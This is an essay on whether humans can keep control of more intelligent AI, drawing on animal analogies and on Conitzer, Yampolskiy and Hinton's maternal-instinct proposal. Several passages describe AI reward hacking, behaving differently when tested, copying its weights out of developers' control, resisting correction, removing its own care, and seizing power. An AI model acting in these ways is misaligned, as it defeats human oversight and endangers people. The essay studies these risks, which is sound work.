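A simple bargain needs few shared concepts, but instructions may need many more. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow succeeded in aligning humans with their interests. The humans willingly do what the ants want in the ants' own terms, which may differ from what humans think is good for ants. He tells the story through seven short memoirs by these humans.

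The humans in memoir 1 stand for an AI that sticks to the tasks people give it. They build bridges for their ant colony and spear any anteater that comes near. They never study anything else, so when a disease starts killing the ants, the humans don't know what to do.

In Memoir 2, the humans stand for an AI that maximises a reward, and the ants stand for its designers. The humans feel deep satisfaction when they kill an anteater near a colony, so they cover the land with anteater farms, release the anteaters beside the ants and kill them. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Conitzer's ants could not have predicted the farms or understood them afterwards, whereas researchers often tell such stories as if the designers should have seen the problem coming.

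The ants could try to prevent such surprises by restricting what humans do, and memoirs 3 to 5 describe three ways of doing this:

- In memoir 3, humans may study in their spare time but must act much as before, like an AI trained to copy human demonstrations. They identify the fungus that is killing the ants, and go on building bridges.
- In memoir 4, they may only give information, like the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and others have proposed. They can tell ants where to find food, but they can't explain infection.
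- In memoir 5, they may act on their own theories, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony. An antifungal is too far beyond the ants' understanding, so they may not use one, and many colonies collapse.

In Memoir 6, humans may do almost anything as long as they leave certain sacred things alone, such as the anthill. The humans fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, which have to stay on Earth because moving them would break the rule.

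In memoir 7, the humans resemble an AI that is uncertain about people's preferences and tries to learn them from behaviour. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster, so humans build them spaceships. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would hardly be an ant. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure, humans would be acting on their own idea of what is good for ants.

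If the ants allow only what they understand, they lose most of the help humans could give them. If they allow more, they can't tell whether humans are curing them or farming anteaters. They might judge results instead of methods, as a patient who knows nothing about bacteria can still tell that his fever has gone. But the anteater farms came from rewarding a result, so the ants would have to pick one that humans couldn't achieve in some horrible way. Some results would also come too late for the ants to correct anything.

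The memoirs therefore expose a gap in these methods if AI becomes as far superior to people as people are to ants. Conitzer suspects that many researchers have something less extreme in mind, and considers several possibilities. One is that AI ends up only somewhat smarter than people, who could still follow its reasoning with enough effort and help. He doubts this because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of intelligence, and because they still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century.

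He finds it more realistic that AI would be far ahead of people in some respects, such as speed or engineering, and behind in others. Such an AI might kill everyone, perhaps with an engineered organism, without understanding the world better than people do. It might be a shallow imitator of people, dangerous because of its speed and scale. Or it might be able to build a superintelligence without being one, in which case people would want it to refuse, or to help them with alignment first. An AI might also surpass people intellectually but have no way of knowing what it is like to be human, so people would still have something to tell it. The methods in the memoirs could be valuable in cases like these.

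Conitzer thinks that aligning an AI as far above people as people are above ants would require answering some of the hardest questions in philosophy, such as whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them, and people might feel safer leaving decisions to it. But he asks whether people would accept the result if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity die out and filling the universe with lizards. He doesn't recommend giving up, since computer scientists often find useful approximate solutions to problems they can't solve exactly.

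### Is permanent control impossible?

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. He thinks no safe design for a superintelligence exists.

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, without waiting for an order, it takes the passenger to the gym because it thinks the exercise would be good for him. Yampolskiy concludes that people can be protected or have their wishes respected, but not both.

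He is right that the passenger on his way to the gym is not in control, however good the exercise is for him. But the choice is less stark than he suggests, because a passenger who can overrule the car about which rest stop to use benefits from its judgement and keeps the final say. It is unclear whether the passenger could still overrule a car that was much cleverer than he was and wanted to go to the gym.

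Yampolskiy's proof that explicit control of AI is impossible rests on a paradox. If someone orders an AI to "Disobey!", obeying the order means disobeying it, and vice versa. This shows that no agent can carry out every possible order, regardless of its intelligence. A parent who gives a toddler the same order confuses the child but doesn't lose control of it.

He also wants safety and control with 100 per cent certainty, and argues that partial safety is not enough when humanity could die out. Engineers can't offer certainty about a bridge either, but his worry is more serious because he wants control to last "permanently". Any constant yearly risk of losing control, however small, makes losing it almost certain eventually. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, people have only about a 37 per cent chance of keeping control for a century.

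The yearly risk could fall over time, though. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the chance of ever losing control is less than 2 per cent. Permanent control is therefore possible in principle if people can reduce the risk fast enough. Yampolskiy expects control to weaken as AI becomes more capable, and he may be right, but he hasn't proved it.

He also argues that whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is. People would then need something still more intelligent to control the controller, and so on without end. This argument assumes what he is trying to prove, that a less intelligent controller always fails. Checking work can be easier than doing it. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. Checking a superintelligence's work may be much harder, but the difficulty will depend on the work.

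Yampolskiy supports his case with impossibility results from many fields, including limits on what one program can prove about another. These results mostly rule out perfect or fully general methods, but developers could choose to build only systems they know how to check. He quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people call something "impossible" either when they have a mathematical proof that it can't be done or when they can't see any way to do it. Yampolskiy sets out to give a proof, but he mostly gives reasons to think that nobody has found a way.

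His argument is stronger when he asks people who think the problem is solvable to show how. He sees no evidence that a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one indefinitely. No case from history or nature could provide that evidence, because none has lasted indefinitely, but real cases can show how long a weaker party has kept control and what it relied on.

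## Animals that live safely with a stronger partner or steer it

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse is a reef fish, at most 8 centimetres long, that eats parasites off other fish, which biologists call its clients. Each wrasse keeps to a few cubic metres of reef, known as a cleaning station, and the clients come to it. A client stops swimming and spreads its fins while the wrasse picks over its skin and gills, and sometimes the inside of its mouth. On an average day, a wrasse has 2,297 clients and eats 1,218 parasites, according to *Long-Term Effects of the Cleaner Fish Labroides dimidiatus on Coral Reef Fish* (Waldie, Blomberg and colleagues, 2011).

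In *Biological Markets*, Bshary and Noë (2003) estimate that about 15 per cent of the cleaner wrasse's client species hunt fish of its size. These predators are much stronger than the cleaner, yet biologists have rarely reported seeing one attack at a cleaning station.

### Why the predator leaves the cleaner alone

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that a cleaner is worth more to a predator as a repeated service than as a single meal. Clients typically come for cleaning 5 to 30 times a day, so a predator that ate its cleaner would soon need another. The predator is like the warlord who buys his boots from a village he could loot. Its restraint depends on how easily it could replace the cleaner.

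Scientific American's *How to Keep an Ocean Sunfish Clean* counts some 131 species of fish and shrimp that clean other fish, but Waldie and colleagues found that the others did not make up for the loss of the cleaner wrasse. They compared seven small reefs on the Great Barrier Reef, which researchers had kept free of the wrasse for eight and a half years, with nine similar reefs that still had it. Fish that spend their lives on one reef were 37 per cent less abundant where the wrasse was missing, and two species of damselfish were smaller.

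This is good evidence that clients benefit from cleaning, but weaker evidence for Trivers's explanation, because damselfish don't eat cleaners and the experiment didn't test why predators spare them. Bshary and Noë noted in 2003 that nobody had yet tested Trivers's idea, and that predators may sometimes eat cleaners.

Cleaners also seem to calm dangerous clients. Alexandra Grutter varied how hungry some coral trout were and how many parasites they carried, then watched how cleaners treated them. The cleaners did more "tactile dancing" for hungry trout than for well-fed ones, according to the University of Queensland's *Dancing their way out of a fishy situation* (2004). A dancing cleaner beats the rear of its body up and down close to the client, often touching it. The number of parasites made no difference, which suggests that the cleaners were responding to the danger rather than the amount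 of food.

Bshary and Würth (2001), in *Cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus manipulate client reef fish by providing tactile stimulation*, found a similar pattern in the wild. They watched 12 cleaners in Egypt for 112 hours. Among clients that kept still, the cleaners stroked predators with their fins more than they stroked harmless fish. A cleaner can't feed while stroking a client because its mouth points away from it. When a client turned aggressive, stroking was more likely than fleeing to calm it. An earlier researcher found that clients behave towards a turning brush much as they do towards a cleaner, so they may like the touch itself.

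In *Cleaner fish cause predators to reduce aggression toward bystanders at cleaning stations* (2008), Cheney, Bshary and Grutter put predatory wrasse about 35 centimetres long into tanks with a cleaner fish, another fish of the same size as the cleaner, or neither, and then added small prey fish. The predators chased two of the three prey species significantly less when a cleaner was present, and generally chased less the more the cleaner had stroked them. The predators ate three prey fish during the study, all in tanks without a cleaner. The experiment measured the safety of bystanders rather than that of the cleaner.

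Living like this may be stressful. *Face Your Fears* reports that the sight of a predator raised stress hormones in cleaning gobies, a group of Caribbean cleaner fish, and that gobies in the wild cleaned predators for longer than harmless clients. Cleaners are mostly unharmed, and they can influence what a predator does for a few seconds, but they don't control where it goes or what else it eats.

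### The larger fish usually does the punishing

Cleaner fish would rather eat a client's mucus than its parasites. Biologists call eating mucus cheating, and they can count the bites because a bitten client visibly jolts. Bshary and Noë report that after a bite, parrotfish that range over several cleaning stations chose a different one for their next visit about 90 per cent of the time. Clients with only one station in reach usually chased the cleaner. After a chase, the client typically didn't jolt at all at its next meeting with that cleaner, compared with an average of about five jolts per 100 seconds. Predators hardly ever jolted, probably because a cleaner that bites a predator risks its life.

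Bshary and Grutter (2005), in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, tested whether these responses change what cleaners eat. They caught 24 cleaners and offered them plastic plates with bits of prawn and fish flake. The plates stood in for clients, the prawn for mucus and the flake for parasites. At first, 91 per cent of the cleaners' choices were prawn. Bshary and Grutter then split the cleaners into three groups of eight. Eating prawn made the plate go away in one group and chase the cleaner round the tank for a second or two in another. In the control group, nothing happened.

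After six training trials, the researchers offered every cleaner a plate that didn't react. The control group now ate prawn first every time. The other two groups ate significantly less prawn than they had at the start, so either leaving or chasing can make a cleaner eat against its preference.

In all these cases the client, usually the larger fish, disciplines the cleaner. A cleaner that cheats a predator takes only a little mucus, but a predator cheats by eating the cleaner, which then can't punish it. Cleaner fish are therefore a poor precedent for a weaker party controlling a stronger one through punishment.

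Cleaner fish and the fish they clean show the value of being able to leave. *From parasitism to mutualism* (Johnstone and Bshary, 2002) models a partnership in which only one side can cheat. Cooperation can last if the other side has enough control over when the encounter ends, but it turns into exploitation as that control weakens. Bshary and Noë report that some fish jolt about 20 times per 100 seconds when they visit cleaners in large schools, against about five when the same species visit alone. Bshary and Noë suggest that a fish in a school stays as long as the school does, even if a cleaner bites it. When researchers gave cleaners an anaesthetised surgeonfish, which had no parasites and could not leave, most of them scraped its skin even though there was prawn in the tank.

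We can compare today's AI companies to the cleaners and their customers to the clients. Customers who can switch to another company have some power over one whose AI serves them badly. But a client fish feels a bite at once, while someone who takes bad financial advice from an AI may not find out for years. A firm that has moved all its work onto one system is also more like a fish in a school, because leaving would disrupt everything else it does.

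### A fungus that steers ants

Parasites can have much more power over a partner than cleaners do. *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* (Hughes, Andersen and colleagues, 2011) describes ants in a Thai rainforest infected with the fungus *Ophiocordyceps*. The ants normally nest high in the canopy, but infected ones come down to low plants, bite into the veins on the undersides of leaves and die there. The fungus then grows out from behind the ant's head. Biologists think the ant's position helps the fungus spread its spores. *Multiomic interpretation of fungus-infected ant metabolomes during manipulated summit disease* reports that, earlier in the infection, ants stray from their foraging trails, communicate less with their nestmates and have convulsions.

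Fungi that kill insects usually enter through the outer shell. According to *Viral- and fungal-mediated behavioral manipulation of hosts*, a spore sticks to the shell, sprouts, and breaks through with enzymes and pressure. Its cells then multiply in the fluid inside the body. *Mechanisms behind the Madness* concludes that fungi steer their hosts through both physical interference and chemical signals to nerves and muscles, and describes using electron microscopes to study infected ants' jaw muscles. *Robust manipulation of the behavior of Drosophila melanogaster by a fungal pathogen* says that this kind of control evolved several times among fungi, but that its molecular mechanisms are still poorly understood.

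The fungus has no brain, but it can control an ant, which has one, because it is inside the ant's body and can act directly on its muscles and nerves. Intelligence doesn't decide this conflict, just as force doesn't decide whether a rider can control a stronger horse. The case therefore only seems to contradict Hinton's claim that the baby is the only model of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

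Hinton could also reply, as he did about Covid, that a fungus makes no decisions. It can't send the ant somewhere new or change what it does if the forest burns down. Natural selection gave it one routine, which *Species-specific ant brain manipulation by a specialized fungal parasite* (de Bekker, Quevillon and colleagues, 2014) describes as specific to the species of ant. The routine kills the ant and benefits only the fungus.

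### Breeding foxes to be tame

In domestication, the more intelligent side is in control. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev's team began breeding silver foxes for tameness, with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that the team bred only foxes that were friendly towards an experimenter, for example by whining and wagging their tails, which were about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females in each generation. The team sometimes brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding.

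Most of the original foxes met people with fear, aggression or both. *Human Social Evolution* recounts that several generations later, their descendants sought people out. *The domestication of the larynx* reports that within six generations the team also saw traits it hadn't selected for, including white spots, floppy ears and curly tails. It adds that a similar experiment with wild-caught rats produced unselected changes too. Biologists call these traits together the domestication syndrome, and some think that selection for tameness causes it.

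One objection is that the foxes weren't wild to begin with, because farmers had already bred them in captivity for about 50 years. *Fear and Foxes* traces some of their ancestry to Prince Edward Island in Canada, whose foxes had fine fur and could reproduce in captivity. It also calls the evidence for a domestication syndrome problematic, partly because the supposed signs vary. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* accepts the syndrome but rejects tameness as the cause. The list of by-products is also uncertain. *The domestication of the larynx* includes tail-wagging, but *Geometric morphometric investigation* gives it as one of the behaviours that the team selected for.

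These criticisms mostly concern the by-products and how quickly breeders could tame a wild animal. They don't undermine the finding that selection made farm foxes friendlier. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people can shape another species' dispositions by choosing which individuals reproduce, without knowing how their brains work.

AI developers do something similar when they reward a model for behaving well in training. But an AI might know that it was being tested and change its behavior, which Hinton calls the "Volkswagen effect", whereas a fox didn't know that its reaction to a hand would decide whether it could breed. Belyaev's team also tested foxes in roughly the situation it cared about, an encounter with a person. Developers need to know how an AI would behave if it could take over, but they can't safely test that by giving it the chance.

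### The parasite's access and the developer's

The table applies the five questions from the start of the report to each animal under restraint.

| Question | Predator (by a cleaner) | Ant (by a fungus) | Fox (by people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who put the restraint in place? | Evolution | Evolution | People, over many generations of breeding |
| Can the animal replace what the other side supplies? | Only if another cleaner is nearby | The fungus supplies nothing it needs | A caged fox can't find its own food |
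| Can the other side see misbehaviour? | Yes, but often too late to escape | The fungus doesn't need to | Yes, by approaching the fox |
| Do the restrained animals act separately? | Yes | Yes, each infection works on one ant | Yes |
| Would the restraint survive a wider gap or self-alteration? | Not if the predator could clean itself | Not if the ant could remove the fungus | Not if foxes could choose how they were bred |

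The fungus is the most interesting case for AI because developers, like the fungus, have access to the inside of what they want to control. They can read and change an AI's weights, and they don't need to be more intelligent than the AI to do so. In some ways their access is better than the fungus's, because they can copy a model, try a change on the copy and discard the copy if the change goes wrong. Training also makes a huge number of small corrections, so it can quickly do some of what took natural selection many generations.

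But natural selection shaped the fungus by the result that mattered, which was whether its spores spread. Fungi that failed to steer their ants left fewer descendants, and the species survived those failures. Developers mostly correct an AI for what it does in training and tests. If they get its behaviour wrong in a situation where it could seize power, they may not get another attempt.

Developers also want much more from an AI than the fungus needs from an ant, which only has to climb down, bite a leaf and die. They want the AI to do useful work in situations they haven't foreseen, and to go on accepting correction afterwards. A method that works on one model may not work on the next, much as a fungus adapted to one ant species may fail to steer another.

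Access to an AI's weights gives people a real advantage, but they can lose it as the AI becomes more capable. An ant can't study the fungus or move its mind into another body, whereas a capable AI could learn how developers train it and might copy its weights to a computer they don't control. If developers leave more of the training to AI, they may keep only formal authority over the weights.

### What people could still supply

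The cleaner's safety depends instead on being hard for the predator to replace. People currently have the same advantage over AI. They build and repair the power stations and chip factories that AI needs, so an AI that got rid of them tomorrow would soon stop working. This could remain true for some time after AI became more intelligent than people, because robots and factories take time to build.

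It probably wouldn't stay true forever. A predator with parasites can't invent a cleaning machine, but an advanced AI would be good at inventing machines.

The only services that seem safe from replacement by machines are those that count because a human provides them, such as a person's approval or a first-hand account of human life. But an AI indifferent to people might not want these services. If it wanted human approval for its own sake, people would be relying more on its motives than on its need for people. Even that wouldn't guarantee good treatment, since the AI might keep only a few people and make them approve.

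An AI could also be wrong about what it needs. In some early experiments, researchers removed cleaner fish from reefs for as long as two years and found no effect on the number of parasites or fish. In Waldie and colleagues' study, removing cleaners had no measurable effect on the number of resident species after 18 months, but the number was 23 per cent lower after eight and a half years. A predator can inherit a habit of sparing cleaners without knowing any of this. An AI that worked out for itself whether to keep people would have to get the answer right, and it might wrongly conclude from a short trial without them that it didn't need them.

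## Infants, pets and the proposal to give AI maternal instincts

A newborn baby can't pay its mother, threaten her or do any work for her, but she still gets up at night to feed it. If people can't count on staying useful to advanced AI, they would be much safer with an AI that valued them anyway, which is what Hinton wants developers to build.

### The proposal from 2025 to 2026

Hinton presented the idea in Las Vegas in August 2025 as the alternative to dominating AI, an approach he expected to fail. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, as Rogelberg reported. *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) reports that he prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but not your mother. When an interviewer asked him that November whether work on the proposal had begun, he answered "Not really", as quoted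 in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026).

In Toronto in spring 2026, Hinton said that developers should make AIs care more about people than about themselves. According to one of his slides, such AIs would want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential". He said only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones, and called the proposal the best he could do so far, BetaKit reports. Back in Las Vegas in August, he told Egan that developers might succeed because people were still in control.

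In October he discussed the idea at a science festival in Tenerife. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) covers an interview he gave there and notes that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligent system put human safety first.

### Would a caring AI keep its care?

An AI that could rewrite its own code could presumably remove its instinct to care for people. Hinton responded in Tenerife that developers should design it not to want to, according to Magdaleno's report for the news agency EFE. Hinton compared this to a mother who may long for sleep while her baby cries but wouldn't give up her instincts, because she knows the baby would suffer. In 2025, he had said that "most" caring AIs would keep the instinct because they wouldn't want people to die.

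The reasoning is sound within limits. Agents judge a change to their aims by their current aims. For example, a father who loves his daughter would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to her, even if it would help him sleep better.

But this works only if the father wants his daughter to be well. A parent who gets up at night because crying is unpleasant could solve the problem with earplugs or the pill. Similarly, an AI that had learned to dislike signs of human distress would have a reason to delete that dislike. The two motives produce much the same behaviour until the AI can rewrite itself, so developers could easily mistake one for the other.

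It may also not be enough for most AIs to keep caring about people. If 99 per cent of 1,000 AIs did, ten would not. Hinton expects the other 990 to protect people, and they might, depending on whether the ten gained an advantage by no longer devoting resources to humans.

Even if developers fully succeeded in giving an AI maternal instincts, it would protect its care for humans as it stood, including any mistakes. If they had taught it a slightly wrong idea of human welfare, it would resist correction for the same reason that the father refuses the pill.

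### What makes a parent respond

Much of what biologists know about parental care comes from rodents. Virgin female rats usually avoid pups. Around the time a rat gives birth, changes in several hormones, including oestrogen, prolactin and oxytocin, prepare her to nurse the pups and carry them back to the nest. Hormones aren't essential, though. Jay Rosenblatt (1967), in *Nonhormonal Basis of Maternal Behavior in the Rat*, found that virgin females, males and females without ovaries all began to look after pups after being kept with them for several days.

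*Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour* (Wu, Autry and colleagues, 2014) identifies cells deep in the mouse brain that promote parental care. Virgin male mice usually attack pups. When the researchers activated these cells with light, the males attacked less and groomed the pups instead. Destroying the cells impaired parental care in both sexes. *Antagonistic circuits mediating infanticide and maternal care in female mice* (Mei, Yan and colleagues, 2023) identifies a second group of cells that drives females to attack pups. The two groups inhibit each other, and motherhood shifts the balance towards care.

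A mouse does not become more intelligent when it starts grooming a pup it previously wanted to bite. This supports Hinton's assumption that care and intelligence are separate, so developers could in principle add care to an intelligent AI. It also means we can't expect AI to become caring just by becoming more intelligent. Researchers who can switch care on can also switch it off, and an AI with access to its own weights could do the same to itself.

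The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. In Boran's summary, a machine could at best simulate caring, and the simulation might stop when its incentives changed. The chemistry seems to matter less than Thagard suggests, because people would be just as safe with an AI that felt nothing if concern for them reliably governed its actions. His worry about incentives is more serious, because an AI that acts kindly because kindness is rewarded has a reason to stop when something else is rewarded more. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes a reply that agrees with Thagard but says the problem isn't merely biochemical, because simulated emotion is strategic.

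In humans, experience and other people play a large part too. Harrison Dupré writes in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* that many women don't bond with their baby at once, and that research suggests the bond often develops over time. She doubts that a "maternal instinct" exists, and cites the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argues that men constructed the idea over decades and called it science.

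This objection applies more to the word "instinct" than to the proposal itself. If parents partly learn to care, a learning system might learn to care too. But Hinton himself mentioned that mothers also face social pressure to look after their children, and that pressure would be hard to reproduce. Relatives, neighbours and social workers can all put pressure on a neglectful mother, whereas a superintelligent AI would face pressure only from other AIs, and only if they objected to the neglect.

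### How far parental care goes

The biologist Robert Trivers showed in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974) why a mother's interests and her baby's don't fully coincide. Let $B$ be how much one more feed improves the baby's prospects, and $C$ how much it harms the prospects of her future babies. She is equally related to all of them, so natural selection favours mothers who go on feeding while

$$B > C$$

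The baby carries all of its own genes but shares, on average, only half of them with a full brother or sister. Selection therefore favours babies who demand more while

$$B > \tfrac{1}{2}C$$

If $B$ is 3 and $C$ is 4, the mother's genes do better if she refuses and the baby's do better if it screams. If her next baby will have a different father, the half becomes a quarter and the conflict lasts longer. Weaning is the familiar example. A mother responds to crying because it is usually a useful signal, but she has also evolved to refuse some of what her baby cries for.

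Nothing in an AI corresponds to the genes a mother shares with her baby. In principle, developers could still make it value people more than any mother values her baby, which is what Hinton asks for. But it would be caring for about eight billion people whose demands conflict, so it would have to refuse many of those demands however much it cared.

Mothers sometimes refuse to care for their infants at all. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argues in *Mother Nature* (1999) that a human mother's commitment depends on circumstances such as how much help she can expect and how likely the baby is to survive. Some mothers who lacked support killed their newborns. In past centuries, European parents left enormous numbers of babies at foundling homes, and in many of these homes most of the babies died. These mothers had the same hormones and the same kind of brain as other mothers, so the biology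 Hinton wants to imitate doesn't guarantee care even in humans.

A related criticism is that the proposal rests on a fantasy of the selfless mother. Real mothers get exhausted, have bills to pay and want lives of their own. Some keep serving demanding adult children long after they should stop, and some dominate their children and call it love. One reply is that exhaustion comes from having a body and other things to care about, and developers needn't give an AI either. They could avoid giving it a body, but avoiding other concerns is harder, because people want AI to do much besides looking after them, and that other work would compete with people for energy and computers.

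Boran calls the metaphor sexist, though not necessarily in intent, because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. She has a point, and the biological evidence for parental care isn't limited to mothers. Abraham, Hendler and colleagues (2014), in *Father's brain is sensitive to childcare experiences*, scanned 89 new parents. In men who were raising a baby without a mother, the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, responded to the baby about as strongly as it did in mothers. "Parental care" would describe the proposal just as well. Boran prefers governance and accountability to AI mothers. People would need both to decide whom a caring AI should care for, but they would still have to work out how to govern an AI much cleverer than they are.

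### Cats, dogs and cuckoos

House cats also benefit from parental care. For thousands of years they have got food from humans, a far more intelligent species, partly by sounding like human babies. In *The cry embedded within the purr*, McComb, Taylor and colleagues (2009) recorded cats purring when they wanted food and when they didn't. Fifty people listened to the recordings and generally judged the food purrs more urgent and less pleasant, even if they had never owned a cat. The food purrs contain a high-pitched component at frequencies similar to those of a baby's cry, and they sounded less urgent when the researchers removed it.

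A cat can get its owner out of bed, but the owner decides where the cat lives, whether it has kittens and when a vet will put it down. The cat has about as much control as the baby in Hinton's example, though the baby will gain more as it grows up and the cat will not.

Dogs seem able to raise their owners' oxytocin, a hormone involved in care. In *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds*, Nagasawa, Mitsui and colleagues (2015) left dogs with their owners for half an hour. Oxytocin rose in the owners whose dogs gazed at them longest. Hand-raised wolves rarely gazed at their owners, whose oxytocin did not rise. In a second experiment, the researchers sprayed oxytocin into dogs' noses. Female dogs then gazed longer and their owners' oxytocin rose, but male dogs showed no such effect. The samples were small, so the evidence for a loop between gaze and oxytocin is only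 suggestive. Humans also bred dogs for their behaviour towards people, so the stronger party did much to shape the animal that now appeals to it.

Cuckoos exploit the parental care of other birds. The female lays in another bird's nest, and her chick pushes out the host's eggs or young. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls that mimic a brood*, asked why reed warblers bring one cuckoo chick as much food as a whole brood of their own. Size alone didn't explain it, because the warblers brought less food to a lone blackbird or thrush chick as big as a cuckoo. But a cuckoo chick calls so fast that it sounds like a nestful of hungry warblers. When the researchers played cuckoo calls from a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush chick, the warblers fed it at the same rate as they fed a cuckoo chick.

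Hosts have evolved defences. Many throw out eggs that look wrong, and occasionally throw out one of their own by mistake. Superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandon some cuckoo chicks. Female fairy-wrens sing to their eggs, and their chicks later beg with a note from the mother's song. This note helps the parents recognise their own chicks, because cuckoo chicks usually lack it.

An AI that cared for whatever seemed helpless and human could be deceived, much as cuckoos trick other birds into raising their chicks. Software can already imitate a person in distress, and it could produce a million such imitations. The AI might then neglect real people for simulated ones, or obey whoever was best at faking need. A cleverer AI should be better at spotting fakes, but it would also notice when real people faked distress to get their way. People's safety would then depend on whether the AI had the right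 idea of whom it should care for.

### Genes and brains

Babies, cats and cuckoo chicks all benefit from a parental response that evolved by natural selection, but people would have to build that response into an AI themselves, before it became too strong for them to alter.

One comparison likens people to genes and superintelligent AI to the brains that genes build. Genes can't see, learn or plan, but brains can, and they mostly do what spreads the genes. This suggests that something even less intelligent than a baby has controlled something more intelligent than itself.

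Genes produce this result by giving an animal a sense of what is good and bad for it. David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated the process in *Interactions between learning and evolution* (1991). Their virtual creatures lived among food, obstacles and predators. Each had one network that chose actions and a second, fixed by its genes, that rated how well things were going. The creatures received no rewards from the world, so they learned from the second network's ratings. A creature with a bad rating network could learn to run towards predators and get better at it with practice, which made it more likely to be eaten. Over many generations, the creatures that survived were those whose rating networks happened to treat food as good and predators as bad.

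Evolution needed an immense number of failures to get this right, and people can't risk many with AI. This is a weaker reason for pessimism than it seems, because evolution solves every problem by trial and error, even those an engineer would find easy. The number of failures is therefore little evidence of how hard the problem is. However, the success of genes gives no reason to expect success without those failures.

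The success is also incomplete. People understand reproduction better than any other animal does, and many of them use contraception, which seriously weakens their genes' control over their behaviour. Yet people who limit their families usually love the children they have, and people who adopt love children who carry none of their genes. The general aim of spreading genes gave way once people became clever enough to get round it, but attachment to a particular child has survived better. If that pattern held for AI, developers would do better to instil many specific attachments than one general goal.

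Training can make many small corrections, as natural selection did, but selection also acted on mothers who had complete power over their newborns, and lines of mothers who misused that power died out. Developers can't safely give an AI complete power over people to see whether it misuses it, so they have to shape its care while it is weak and hope that it will still care once it is powerful.

The weaker side can also usually return the stronger one's favors during training. An AI that learned to cooperate with partners who could reward or punish it might learn only reciprocity, and stop cooperating when people had nothing left to offer. Training it to be kind to those who can never return the kindness, such as animals, might help. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes training a language model on compassion and then asking it how to persuade humans to give AI more autonomy.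 The version without this training rambled about humans' destructive nature, while the trained one recommended making AI truly helpful and honest. The trained model's answer is more pleasant, but a single reply is very little evidence of what a model would do with power.

### Attempts to build care into machines

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025, replied to Hinton that developers should build such instincts into AI. He called the proposal a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", in which a system can act only to achieve goals that people set, within guardrails. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun* lists submission to humans and empathy as his two main guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he would also include many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm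 near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun adds that parental instincts extend to helpless creatures of other species, even ones that people might otherwise eat.

An AI couldn't unlearn a rule that was wired in, if the wiring held. But empathy differs from the rule about the knife because someone has to specify what counts as empathy in every situation. LeCun's two guardrails, submission and empathy, can also conflict. For example, if a patient orders his AI to stop nagging him about his heart pills, the AI can't both obey him and keep reminding him out of empathy.

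*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) proposes raising a model rather than wiring it. Developers would build values in from the start of training by presenting the training text as first-person experience in a careful order, much as a child grows up. The paper explicitly leaves the concrete solutions to others.

Some researchers have tried to produce care in small simulated worlds. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) studies agents that have to keep an internal state, such as energy, within safe limits. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) reports that in work of this kind, agents that could only observe a partner's state didn't help it. They appeared to help only when the partner's state directly affected their own. Empathy in people may work the same way, but an agent that helps to relieve its own trouble could also do so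 by cutting the link, without helping its partner.

Balogh's preprint of November 2026 is the most direct attempt to implement Hinton's proposal. A "mother" network trains a "child" network in a small simulated world where people get thirsty and ask for water. The child can bring water, replace poisoned water, or work on its own task, which earns it reward. If the child proposes a harmful action, the mother ends the child's turn and takes the right action instead. The child learns from the mother's judgements to score how acceptable each action is for the person affected, and a veto blocks actions that score too low.

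The veto turned out to be necessary. Balogh first tried penalizing harm, which amounts to raising $c$, the weight of scruples in the inequality about the employee and the payment system. The child received a token of thanks worth 3 for bringing water. With a penalty of 10 for harm, it preferred harm once the reward for its own task exceeded 13, and with a penalty of 1,000, once the reward exceeded 1,003. Any finite penalty can be outweighed if that reward can grow without limit, but a large enough penalty works if the reward has a ceiling. With the veto and some protection during later learning, the child caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes across this world and a second one about saying a harmful word.

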